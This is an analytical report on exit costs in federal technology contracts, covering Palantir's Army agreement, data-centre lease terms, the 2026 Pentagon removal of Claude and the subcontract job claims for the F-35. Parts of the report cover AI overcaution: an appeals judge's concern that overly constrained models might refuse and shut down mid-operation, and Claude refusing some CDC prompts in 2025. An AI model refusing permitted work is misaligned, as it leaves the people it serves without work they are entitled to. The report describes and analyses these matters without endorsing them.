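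| Money committed through orders | $414.1 million | Roughly this at most, less what it had already paid |
| Guaranteed minimum | Undisclosed, probably $13.8 million or less | Nothing more, since orders had almost certainly passed it |

The Army could therefore have owed at most about 4% of the headline figure. The trackers don't agree on every order. For the Army's Vantage data platform order, Federal Compass lists $21.2 million, while HigherGov's *Delivery Order W519TC26F0012* lists $68.9 million. The higher number raises the total to about $462 million, still under 5% of the headline figure.

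The real bill would probably have been smaller, because the Army could end each order for convenience. The Vantage order, at its higher value of $68.9 million, runs for one year, and HigherGov lists the purchase as commercial in its record of the agreement. If the Army cancelled halfway through and Palantir could show $2 million in charges caused by the cancellation, the Army would owe about $36.5 million. If it had paid for the whole year in advance with no right to a refund, it would lose the full $68.9 million. If it waited until the order expired, it would owe nothing extra.

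The order for the Maven Smart System matters more than the other 19 together. It accounted for $252.5 million of the total at the end of 2025. By March 2026 it had reached $270.1 million, with an end date of May 2029, according to federal data reposted in Voidly's *PALANTIR USG INC — Department of Defense*. That is close to the $240 million in the 2026 budget line that pays for Maven, so the Army has probably committed about one year's funding to an order that lasts three and a half years.

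These figures go out of date quickly. An up-to-date assessment of the agreement would have to include the orders of 2026, such as a one-year order from March worth up to $38.7 million, listed in HigherGov's *Delivery Order W56KGY26F0031*. HigherGov also gives the limit for a single order as $1 billion. A few large orders, funded years ahead, could make the agreement much more expensive to leave even if its terms stayed the same.

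### Purchases where the supplier has built for one customer

The Palantir agreement is cheap to leave because Palantir sells much the same software to other customers. A supplier that must first build a factory or data centre for the government will want protection in case the government leaves early.

In a multi-year procurement contract, the government agrees to buy several years' worth of something, usually up to five, although Congress still provides the money one year at a time. If Congress or the agency doesn't fund the next year, the government pays a cancellation charge up to a ceiling in the contract. The charge mainly covers start-up costs that the supplier hasn't yet recovered, so the ceiling falls each year. If a supplier spends $100 million on a production line and recovers it evenly over five years, the charge is at most $80 million after the first year and $20 million after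 the fourth. The government accepts this risk in return for a lower price.

Long computing commitments can cost far more to leave. In an invented example, an agency reserves a dedicated data hall for ten years at $100 million a year, a headline value of $1 billion. The supplier spends $600 million on the building, its power connection and its chips, and another $25 million a year on running the hall. After three years the agency wants to leave, with $700 million still to pay. The charge for leaving depends almost entirely on the contract's exit term.

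| Exit term | Charge after three years |
| --- | --- |
| The agency must pay for the full ten years whether or not it uses the hall | $700 million |
| The agency covers the supplier's lost income, less the running costs it saves | $525 million |
| The same, but the supplier must look for a new tenant, and finds one after a year at $60 million a year | $315 million |
| Only the first five years are firm | $200 million |

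(In the third row, the supplier would have cleared $75 million a year for seven years. It clears $35 million a year for six years instead, and the agency pays the difference.)

The standard clause on termination for convenience protects the government less here than it does for software. Under federal cost rules, a supplier can claim for the lost value of special equipment if it can't reasonably use that equipment in its other work. If the whole hall qualified, the claim would be seven-tenths of $600 million, or $420 million, before profit and settlement costs. If the supplier could rent the same hall to ordinary cloud customers, most of that claim would disappear. It is therefore worth checking before signing whether anything in the design, most obviously special security features or a remote site on a military base, makes the hall useless to other customers.

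Two features of federal law limit the cost of leaving. Agencies generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't yet appropriated, so a firm ten-year commitment needs special legal authority. And GSA's building leases often have a firm term, during which the government owes rent even if it leaves, followed by years in which it can leave with notice. The firm term is therefore a better measure of the exit cost than the full length of the lease.

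### Agreements outside the standard rules

An "other transaction" agreement is a deal for research, prototypes or some production that the FAR doesn't govern. The Pentagon's four AI contracts of 2025, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, took this form. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman explains that the terms are whatever the parties negotiate. A reader can't assume that the agreement includes the standard termination clause or that its settlement formula applies. Many of these agreements include a right to stop, but who pays depends on the text of the agreement. When the administration cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract, outsiders couldn't tell from that figure what the government owed.

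The supplier may also be able to leave. OpenAI has stated that it could end its Pentagon agreement if the government broke the terms, though no outsider has seen the provisions on notice or the time allowed to fix a breach. OpenAI also runs the models on its own cloud and says it has full discretion over their safety filters. An agency that works out only its own cost of leaving overlooks the possibility that the supplier will leave first or change the service.

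AI that arrives as an upgrade to ordinary office software falls under the terms of the base agreement. An agency that wants better terms for the AI feature has to reopen the whole deal, and it usually ends up with the supplier's standard terms. The agency may be able to drop the feature at no charge but face a large charge for leaving the agreement that contains it.

### When leaving is cheap and the system stays

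The Army's Vantage platform, which staff use for troop readiness, logistics, recruiting and financial management, shows how little a low exit charge can mean. The Army extended its use of Vantage in December 2024. *Palantir Extends Army Vantage Deal With $618.9 Million Contract* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) reports that the new contract was worth $400.7 million over up to four years. A federal record that Voidly reposts almost certainly describes this contract. It gives an end date of 15 December 2025 and $103.4 million committed. On that record, the Army used about a quarter of the contract's value and left three years early.

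The Army hadn't left Vantage, though. Four days before the old contract ended, it had placed a one-year order for the same platform under the enterprise agreement. Using the number of ended contracts to measure the government's freedom to leave would therefore wrongly count this one as an exit.

The Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir creates some reasons to stay that would not appear in a termination clause. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, told reporters that the discount grows as the Army buys more, so an office that leaves could raise the price for the offices that remain. He also wants other contractors to buy Palantir's software through the agreement when they build it into the systems they sell to the Army. If they do, dropping Palantir would also mean changing those contractors' products.

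Garciga described the agreement as one the Army could "gracefully exit", and he is right about what the contract charges for leaving. But the Pentagon keeps buying from Palantir, which has received $3.2 billion in federal commitments since 2024, about half of it without competition, according to figures Wakeman cites. In September 2026 the Army awarded the firm a further $48.1 million to modernise ammunition management (Terrill 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*).

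The current Vantage order expires on 15 December 2026. By the method above, the Army could stop using the platform that day without owing anything under the contract for leaving, but its logistics, recruiting and finance staff would have to work without it from the next day.

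## Estimating how long it takes to replace a system in use

If a supplier leaves, how long staff would have to work without the system depends on how quickly the agency can replace up to six things.

| What may need replacing | How to measure it |
| --- | --- |
| The model | Run the agency's own tasks on a rival model and count how many it does equally well |
| The software built around it | Count the prompts (written instructions), automated workflows and agents that rely on the model, then time the rebuilding of a few |
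| Data formats | Count the data connections, export a sample and see whether another product can read it |
| Security approvals | List the rivals that already hold approval for the right level of secrecy, and check how long recent approvals took |
| Users' habits | Count regular users, and time common tasks with and without the system |
| Contractors' products | Ask each prime contractor where its products, and its subcontractors' products, contain the system |

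An agency can measure several of these at once by moving one office to a rival product for two weeks and recording what breaks.

Some of the steps in replacing a system can overlap, so the total time can be shorter than their sum. In an invented example, testing a rival takes two months, security approval twelve, rebuilding the software four and training staff two. Done one after another, these steps take 20 months. If engineers rebuild the software while the approval is under way, the total falls to 16, and if the rival already holds the approval, it falls to eight.

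The agency can then subtract the time it can safely keep the old system running. If the old supplier stays for six months, staff have no system for ten months in the 16-month case and two months in the eight-month case. If the agency is replacing the system because it is dangerous, staff may have no system for the full eight or 16 months.

### The dispute over Claude's use limits

The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 is the fullest test so far of how long replacement takes. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and it was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the undisputed facts of how the relationship broke down.

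In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention.

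Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet control such weapons reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier if it wanted to. The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

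More than an hour before that deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government exclude a firm from defence contracts over dangers such as spying or sabotage, and is usually reserved for foreign adversaries. A formal designation followed on 3 March. The Pentagon and its contractors had six months to phase out Claude.

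### What the removal involved

The department knew the work would be hard. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), published eleven days before the ban, a senior Pentagon official predicted that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". Reuters then interviewed military staff, former officials and contractors for a report that Air Force Times (2026) carried on 19 March. Their complaints cover most of the rows in the table above.

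Much of the difficulty was in the software around the model. The Maven Smart System used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of its platform. Developers elsewhere in the department expected to lose agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data.

Security approvals looked slower still. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Anthropic's company clearance for Top Secret work had taken 18 months of vetting. Because clearance applies to the company and certification to the system, an agency that picks a supplier without clearance may have to wait for both.

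Users lost time, and some resisted. Staff went back to Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets that Claude had handled. Some staff "slow-rolled" the change because they were still building workflows on Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Contractors debated whether to stop using Claude in a way that would let them return to it quickly. An official who orders a removal should therefore expect it to take longer if staff think the order may not last.

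The Pentagon also had to ask its contractors how much they relied on Anthropic, which suggests that it had no complete list. Microsoft told a court that unless it paused the ban, technology firms would have to alter their products and contracts "immediately", which could hamper soldiers, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Some contractors' products contained Claude, while others had only been built with its help. Code that Claude helped to write keeps working without the model, so an agency measuring its dependence needs to decide early whether to count such code.

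Few of the complaints were about data formats, probably because most of the data sat in platforms such as Maven, which stayed in use. So the case is a poor guide to how much work it takes to move data.

### How far the Pentagon got

The department had alternatives to Claude. Contractors considered OpenAI, Google and xAI in March, and three leading labs had been negotiating with the Pentagon before the ban, as Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

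On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the department was on track to finish by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

By that account, the department replaced the model in Maven, its most important AI platform, in perhaps four or five months, and in most of its classified uses in about six and a half. Saunders had expected certification alone to take at least twice as long as the whole Maven change. The Pentagon approves systems for its own networks, so its senior officials could probably speed up approvals in a way that an ordinary programme office could not. An agency without that power should still allow 12 to 18 months for certification.

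Michael did not explain whether his 90% counted systems, users or tasks, and the last tenth may contain the hardest cases. *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, a Russian news report by BFM.ru, had given the same figure and the same end-of-September target on 26 August. Either the number was rough or the work almost stopped in the following two weeks. The six-month deadline, counted from the President's order, passed on 27 August, so the removal overran it by about a month even if the department met its later target.

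It is unclear whether it did. On 26 October Toh and Mullins wrote that it was "far from clear" that the military had ended its reliance on Anthropic's technology. They also cited reports that it was still struggling to remove Claude from essential systems, but the two reports they linked date from March. Those show how hard the job looked at the start, and don't contradict what Michael said six months later. Citing this case as a complete removal would require a later statement from the department defining what it counted.

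### Did users lose anything?

In March one IT contractor called Claude the best model and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Both statements could be accurate, since rival models had six months to improve. But Michael had helped run the dispute and had a strong interest in calling the change a success, and he offered no test results.

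Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. That would be a twelvefold loss, but the official attributed it to GenAI.mil having no way to build agents or connect the model to an email inbox. The complaint is more about the department's platform than the replacement models, and replacing Claude with a better model would not fix it.

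To settle the question, the department would need records of how long common tasks took and how often the answers were right, both before and after the change. An agency that wants to estimate how much its next switch will disrupt work can start keeping these records before problems arise.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had applied supply-chain law to a firm it didn't cover.

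The government's technical case had also narrowed. It had first argued that Anthropic kept a back door into Claude after delivery, but the judge found it undisputed that the company had no such access. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic's two use limits were only contract terms, so the company couldn't enforce them by technical means.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a post in which the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness." At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that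 the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier could be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September the panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make military operations fail.

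One incident gives that worry some support. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. But the Pentagon used a separate version with fewer restrictions. Any model trained to refuse some requests could also fail in the same way, so replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok wouldn't remove the risk of unpredictable refusals.

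On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, seventeen former national security officials who served under both parties supported the request. They warned that no other court can revisit the ruling, so it would govern how the Pentagon treats every defence contractor (Vincent, 21 October).

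The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take up the case because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic and the government agreed that the department could choose its own supplier. The California judge wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". For someone planning to replace a supplier, this matters more than the courts' disagreement. The litigation was about how far the government could punish the company, particularly whether it could stop other firms from dealing with it. If the Pentagon had simply stopped using Claude, it would have faced the same engineering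 work but probably spent far less time in court.

The administration was also less united than the order made it look. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic just after the ban, and by August the government was discussing work with the company on its newer model, Mythos. In early September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic was "back on the right side". Michael replied the next day that the company was still a designated risk, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

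### How far the case carries

The removal is good evidence that a determined executive can replace a model within months when rival suppliers are willing and the platform around it stays. It is much weaker evidence about how long replacing the platform would take. Army officials were defending a purchase when they estimated in 2023 that a substitute for Maven would take several years, and Michael had a reason to make the removal look quick because he was defending it. The two replacement times may therefore be closer than the official figures suggest, but the gap between months and years is wide enough that replacing the platform would probably still take longer.

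Having rivals available was also different from having them installed. In February Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. In September Michael said it had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model". Both men can be right, since several firms wanted the work but the department had put only one firm's model at the centre of its classified work. Michael's reason for wanting several models was that the lead among them can change every month, or even every week. The same arrangement would shorten an emergency removal, because the approvals and much of the rebuilding would already be done. (Contract terms that keep a second supplier ready are a separate matter from the engineering.)

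The most important limit on the case is the reason for the designation. The D.C. Circuit traced it to Anthropic's refusal to accept the department's terms, in an April order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints. Nobody in the government had found that Claude was malfunctioning, so the Pentagon could keep using it while looking for a replacement. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and the military used it in operations against Iran after the ban.

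If testers discovered that a model sometimes invented targets, the department would have to switch it off at once, and its staff would work without it until a replacement was ready. If this had happened with Claude, Maven would have gone without it for at least four months in the middle of a war, assuming the work went at the same speed. The department would be tempted to keep the faulty model running and tell users to be careful, and the temptation would be stronger the longer it expected the replacement to take.

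### Designing systems so that models can be swapped

Engineers can replace a model faster by keeping it separate from everything that depends on it. Wei and Shu (2026) propose this separation for military systems in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, with the Anthropic dispute as their motivating case. They want the state to keep control over which model handles a task, which version runs, what limits apply, what the logs record and who approves an action, even when companies supply all the models.

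In Wei and Shu's design, data enters with a record of its source. One or more commercial models turn it into summaries or options, but never into commands. State-owned software chooses the model, converts the answers into a common format and picks a fallback if a model is unavailable. Further checks apply the state's own rules, a person with the right authority approves any serious action, and a log records the model and version so that operators can return to an earlier one. For any purchase, Wei and Shu suggest asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

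The paper describes its argument as conceptual, not experimental, and withholds its framework's internal methods as trade secrets. This leaves several assumptions for outsiders to test.

- They assume that a common format makes models interchangeable. It lets other software read the answers, but doesn't make one model's answers as good as another's. Prompts that work well with one model often need rewriting for the next.
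- They assume that the state can build and maintain the layer in the middle. Maven has something like it already, but Palantir owns it. Palantir still had to rebuild parts of the platform to remove Claude, so a platform that accepts several firms' models reduces the work without ending it.
- They assume that a substitute will have its security approval when the agency needs it. Their design allows for a model that fails certification, but doesn't make certification any faster.
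- They assume that agencies will accept some loss of performance. Agents and coding tools that users build around one product's special features are often the most useful and the hardest to move. A rule that everything must work with every model would probably rule some of them out.

The Pentagon could check the first of these cheaply, because it now has several firms' models on its networks. It could run the same tasks through each model, switch users to a different model without warning, and record how long they take to recover.

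Wei and Shu also treat a supplier's use limits as a threat to the state's authority, and move the power to set limits into the layer that the state owns. An agency with swappable models can quickly drop one that turns out to be dangerous, but it can just as quickly drop a supplier that warns against a use. The design is safe only if the state writes its own limits to replace the supplier's. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

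## Tracing where a programme's money and jobs go

Ending a contract takes income away from particular places, and the legislators who represent them may object even if the system is easy to replace. Officials can use public records to estimate roughly how many legislators might object and how much their districts could lose.

1. List the prime awards by place of performance, which is where the work happens and may be far from the firm's headquarters. USAspending.gov, the official website for federal spending, takes contract records from the agencies' shared database every day.
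2. Add the subcontracts. Prime contractors must report those they award directly if they are worth more than $30,000, and USAspending displays them.
3. Subtract each subcontract from the prime contractor's total and add it to the subcontractor's, so that no dollar counts twice.
4. Assign each place to a congressional district, using current boundaries, and note which members sit on the armed services and appropriations committees.
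5. Compare the money with local employment, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for every county each quarter. A $5 million order matters more in a county with 3,000 jobs than in Los Angeles.

Stopping after the first step can badly mislead. In June 2026 the Navy awarded Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, a $2.3 billion contract to set up and support operating sites for the aircraft. Fort Worth, Texas, accounted for 85% of the work and Orlando, Florida, for 15%, according to Defence Blog's *Pentagon awards $2.3B F-35 sustainment contract to Lockheed Martin* (2026). That record lists only those two places, although the F-35 has suppliers in nearly every state.

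Subcontract records can show spending in places that the prime contract record leaves out. *Subcontracting in Federal Spending* (Park, Zhou and Zubairy, 2025) gives the example of an $88.1 million contract for airframe parts that Boeing won in 2016. The prime record places all the money in St. Louis, Missouri, but Boeing passed $21.9 million of it to other firms, and the ten largest subcontracts went to eight other states.

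### What the public records leave out

Subcontract reports cover only the first tier, meaning firms that the prime contractor pays directly. When GAO compared four government reporting systems, it found that USAspending had no data on lower-tier suppliers and that only one of the other three had even partial data. *Evaluating the Economic Impact of the F-35*, by the consulting firm AeroDynamic Advisory, estimates that a typical first-tier aircraft supplier spends 50% to 70% of its income, after profit, on its own suppliers, and that a second-tier firm spends 30% to 50%. Ignoring profit, $10 million that reaches a first-tier supplier would send $5 million to $7 million to the second tier and $1.5 million to $3.5 million to the third. A map based on public data therefore misses some districts and overstates how much money stays in those it includes.

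Some first-tier reports are also missing. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2023) found that only about 10% of federal small-business research awards list any subcontracts or similar payments, partly because some firms don't know the rules. Many of these small projects probably had none to report, so the figure doesn't measure how often firms fail to file. Prime records are more reliable. GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2025) found that 34 of 70 agencies hadn't confirmed a required check of their contract data, but those agencies accounted for only 0.26% of the money.

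Classified programmes leave larger gaps in the public record. Northrop Grumman, which builds the B-21 stealth bomber, says in its *B-21 Raider Frequently Asked Questions* that it won't give job figures for the programme because it is classified.

The method works least well for cloud services and access to AI models, because they have no clear place of performance. A model may run in several data centres, and the supplier can move the work between them. The address on the record may be the supplier's office or the agency's, and perhaps nobody's job at either depends on the contract. The official has to ask the supplier which data centres serve the agency and how much of each the contract pays for. If the supplier also sells the same capacity to other customers, cancelling the contract would probably eliminate few local jobs.

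### What a subcontract does for the place that gets it

Economists who study the local effects of defence spending have mostly used prime-award data because subcontract data were sparse until 2011. Park and her co-authors at Texas A&M University and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas linked about 1.4 million Pentagon subcontracts to their prime contracts, then combined them with county employment data for 2011 to 2024 and a commercial database of business sites.

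Firms outside the prime contractor's county received 94% of subcontract spending, and firms outside its state received 78%. Manufacturers and other goods producers received 66%. Firms with at least 50 employees received 62%, even though federal rules require large prime contractors to plan for small subcontractors.

Measuring the effect on jobs is harder, because the government may direct work to places based on how their economies are doing. To deal with this, the economists used each county's share of defence money at the start of the period. When the national total rises, a county that began with a large share is likely to receive more money, whatever the state of its economy. They then estimated separate effects for the prime contract money that stays in a county and the subcontract money that flows into it.

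Over four years, extra prime contract money equal to 1% of a county's earnings raised those earnings by about 0.22%, while the same amount of subcontract money raised them by about 0.08%. Each extra job-year (one job lasting a year) cost about $256,000 through prime contracts and $937,000 through subcontracts.

Park and colleagues attribute 30% to 40% of the difference in firms' hiring to the kind of firm that gets subcontracts, since large manufacturers hire fewer people for each new order. They suggest that unstable relationships help to explain the rest, because a firm that may not keep the work has less reason to hire for it. Holding a prime contract one year made a firm 21 percentage points more likely to hold one the next year, compared with 12 points for a subcontract.

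These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% range for the subcontract figure of roughly $500,000 to more than $4 million per job-year. The evidence that subcontract jobs don't last as long comes from individual firms, whose hiring faded sooner after a subcontract than after a prime contract. The county figures are less clear, because after five years the cost of a subcontract job-year had fallen to $522,000 and the gap in earnings between the two kinds of contract was no longer statistically significant.

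In a widely quoted result from January, Park, Zhou and Zubairy (2026) reported that earlier research understated the local effect of defence spending by about 20% because it ignored subcontracts. In their May 2026 revision, they put the correction to prime-contract estimates at 10% to 20%, found that it wasn't statistically significant, and called the older estimates a reasonable approximation. So studies that used only prime awards were roughly right about a prime contract's effect on a county, but they missed where the subcontract money went.

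A programme can therefore have a wide map and thin local benefits. At the four-year rates, the $66.2 million that Boeing kept in St. Louis would create about 260 job-years, and all its subcontracts together about 23. The largest, for a firm in Huntsville, Alabama, would create about six, and the smallest of the top ten, in Wichita, Kansas, less than half of one. The map covers nine states, but more than 90% of the jobs are in one. (Boeing's share is probably too high, since large manufacturers hire less than the average firm.)

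The job-year figures include only extra employment in a county. A legislator may also hear from people who already worked at the plant and fear losing their jobs, so the figures can understate the political stake.

### One legislator for $10 million, or two

In *The Tragedy of the American Military*, an article in The Atlantic, the journalist James Fallows explained why work is spread so thinly. The blog post *Political Engineering and Defense Contracts in the United States* reproduces the passage. A $10 million parts contract in one district wins the support of one representative. Two $5 million contracts in two districts win the support of two, and three contracts of about $3 million would be better still. Fallows thought everyone involved understood this, including the contractors, the military's buyers and the politicians.

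This arithmetic assumes that a legislator's support depends on whether their constituency gets any of the work, not on how much it gets. The four-year job rates show how heavily the arithmetic relies on this assumption.

| How the contractor places the work | Districts with a stake | Job-years in each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps a $10 million award in one place | 1 | 39 |
| Awards two subcontracts of $5 million | 2 | 5 |
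| Awards three subcontracts of $3 million | 3 | 3 |

Splitting the work between two districts doubles the support if five job-years are enough to win a vote, but it could weaken support if legislators respond to the size of the local benefit. Fallows cites the B-2 bomber as evidence that spreading work builds support, since the bomber's critics in Congress made no progress once Northrop had shown how widely the work was spread. But Spinney recorded that the House refused to pay for more B-2s the following summer. Studies of votes can test more directly whether a small local benefit is enough to win a legislator's support.

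### The F-35 and B-21 supplier maps

Parts for the F-35 come from more than 90 congressional districts, according to a map caption in the same blog post. Lockheed Martin's own count was 49 states and Puerto Rico by January 2026. But a count of states gives a state with ten jobs the same weight as Texas. Using Lockheed's figures, the defence analyst William Hartung found in *Promising the Sky* (2014) that Texas and California had over half of the jobs and that eleven states had fewer than a dozen each. Of the 138 major contractors he identified, 88 were foreign firms working outside the United States.

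The work may have spread since then. Axios' *These states have the most F-35 fighter jet jobs* (2025) lists 43,710 jobs in Texas and 38,520 in California, together about 28% of the 290,000 that Lockheed was claiming by January 2026. A change in how the firms count jobs could also explain the lower share.

Jobs per resident are a better sign of local dependence than state totals. New Hampshire ranks first on that measure, with 319 F-35 jobs per 100,000 people, while Texas isn't in the top three. A map shaded by state total would mislead readers about which states depend most on the programme.

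The supplier counts reach Congress. In spring 2026 governors of both parties wrote to congressional leaders or their own delegations in support of the F-35, and the programme published the letters on its website. Abbott (2026), the governor of Texas, cited 49,000 jobs and 141 suppliers, and asked Congress to buy 85 aircraft. Ohio's governor cited 15,300 jobs and made the same request in almost the same words, which suggests that both letters came from a template. South Carolina's governor, with only 1,700 jobs to cite, gave more space to the state's military bases.

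Such a map can be drawn early in a programme. In October 2015 the Air Force chose Northrop Grumman to build the B-21 bomber. Within months it named seven of the company's main partners and where they would work, while keeping most of the programme secret. *Business as Usual Building a New Bomber*, by Dan Grazier of the Project on Government Oversight, matched the list with members of the committees that oversee or fund the military.

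| Place | Supplier | Committee members named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| East Hartford, Connecticut | Pratt & Whitney | Senators Blumenthal and Murphy |
| Nashua, New Hampshire | BAE Systems | Senators Shaheen and Ayotte |
| St. Louis, Missouri | GKN Aerospace | Senators McCaskill and Blunt |
| Sedro-Woolley, Washington | Janicki Industries | Senator Murray, Representative Larsen |
| Dayton, Ohio | Orbital ATK | Representative Turner |
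| Clearfield, Utah | Orbital ATK | None |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Rockwell Collins | Senator Ernst |
| Wichita, Kansas | Spirit AeroSystems | Senator Moran |

The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because about half of all senators sat on the armed services or appropriations committees at the time. Eight states picked at random would include about six with a senator on one of those committees, and Grazier named senators from six. Several of the firms also had obvious experience. Pratt & Whitney, for example, makes the F-35's engine.

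The decision to publish the list is stronger evidence of political intent than the places on it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bomber Districts Alert*, the Air Force had been under pressure to release the names so that constituent groups could start their advocacy. Northrop Grumman has since counted more than 400 suppliers in 40 states. Without job figures, outsiders can't tell how much any of those states would lose if the programme were cut.

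### How contractors count jobs

Economists usually separate three kinds of jobs. Direct jobs are at the firm that does the work, indirect jobs are at its suppliers, and induced jobs exist because these workers spend their wages on things like rent and restaurants. Contractors often use the words differently. Lockheed's "direct" spending on the F-35 includes payments to suppliers, and its "indirect" figure includes the effects of household spending.

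Lockheed added up its own F-35 work and its spending with suppliers, which came to about $30 billion a year. It then applied a standard multiplier, a ratio that converts spending into wider economic activity. This added another $35 billion, for a total of $65 billion. AeroDynamic Advisory raised the total to $72 billion by adding lower-tier suppliers and more maintenance.

Lockheed called the $72 billion estimate independent, but it had briefed the consultants on its method and given them its supplier data, and they accepted its multiplier. They also don't explain how they avoided double-counting money that Lockheed pays to a supplier and the supplier then pays to its own suppliers.

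Lockheed's job claims have grown quickly.

| Date of the claim | US jobs | Yearly economic impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2014 | 125,000 | Not given |
| December 2017 | 170,000 | $24 billion |
| August 2020 | 254,000 | $49 billion |
| January 2026 | 290,000 | $72 billion |
| November 2026 | 317,000 | $79 billion |

Some of the growth is real, because Lockheed now builds far more aircraft. The 2014 claim is the easiest to check, because Hartung published a rival estimate of 50,000 to 60,000 jobs. Three steps reduce the claim to a more realistic figure.

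The first step is to separate direct jobs from indirect ones. Of the 125,000 F-35 jobs it claimed, Lockheed counted 32,500 as direct and 92,500 as indirect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed exaggerates number of jobs on F-35 program, new report says* (2014).

The next figure to check is the multiplier, the ratio of total jobs to direct jobs, which Lockheed put at 3.8. Hartung argued that this was far out of line with other studies, and his own job total implies a ratio of 1.5 to 1.8. A Lockheed spokesman replied that leading economists accept the company's methods.

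The last step is to divide the spending by the jobs. GAO expected the F-35 to cost an average of $12.6 billion a year through 2037, which is about $100,000 for each job Lockheed claimed. Park and colleagues estimated that prime contracts cost $256,000 per job-year. At that rate, the same money would support about 49,000 job-years a year, and fewer if firms subcontracted much of the work.

Hartung has long criticised Pentagon spending, so it is useful that a separate method gives a similar estimate. The match is partly luck, because $12.6 billion is an average over more than two decades and the two methods count jobs differently. Still, both suggest a figure less than half of Lockheed's.

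The ratio of total to direct jobs has barely changed. The November 2026 figure on Lockheed Martin's *Economic Impact* page is 84,000 direct and 233,000 indirect jobs, or 3.8 in total for each direct job. Applying Hartung's 2014 discount reduces the total to about 127,000 to 152,000. Someone assessing the programme could use 84,000 as the number of people whose work is closely tied to it, and treat any estimate above 150,000 as advocacy.

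### When job claims failed to stop cuts

Industry groups have also used job forecasts to protect the whole defence budget. After Congress passed the Budget Control Act in 2011, which threatened automatic cuts, the Aerospace Industries Association paid for studies of the likely effects. According to the Cato Institute's *Lies, Damned Lies, Defense Job Statistics*, one study forecast that a $45 billion cut in Pentagon purchases would destroy 1,006,315 jobs, or one job for every $45,000. At $256,000 per job, the number would be about 176,000. Brookings' *The Cracked Crystal Ball* makes a similar check on a forecast of 1.09 million lost jobs. For that forecast to be right, a 10% budget cut would have had to eliminate nearly a third of all the jobs that the aerospace and defence industry supported, including those that depended on passenger jets.

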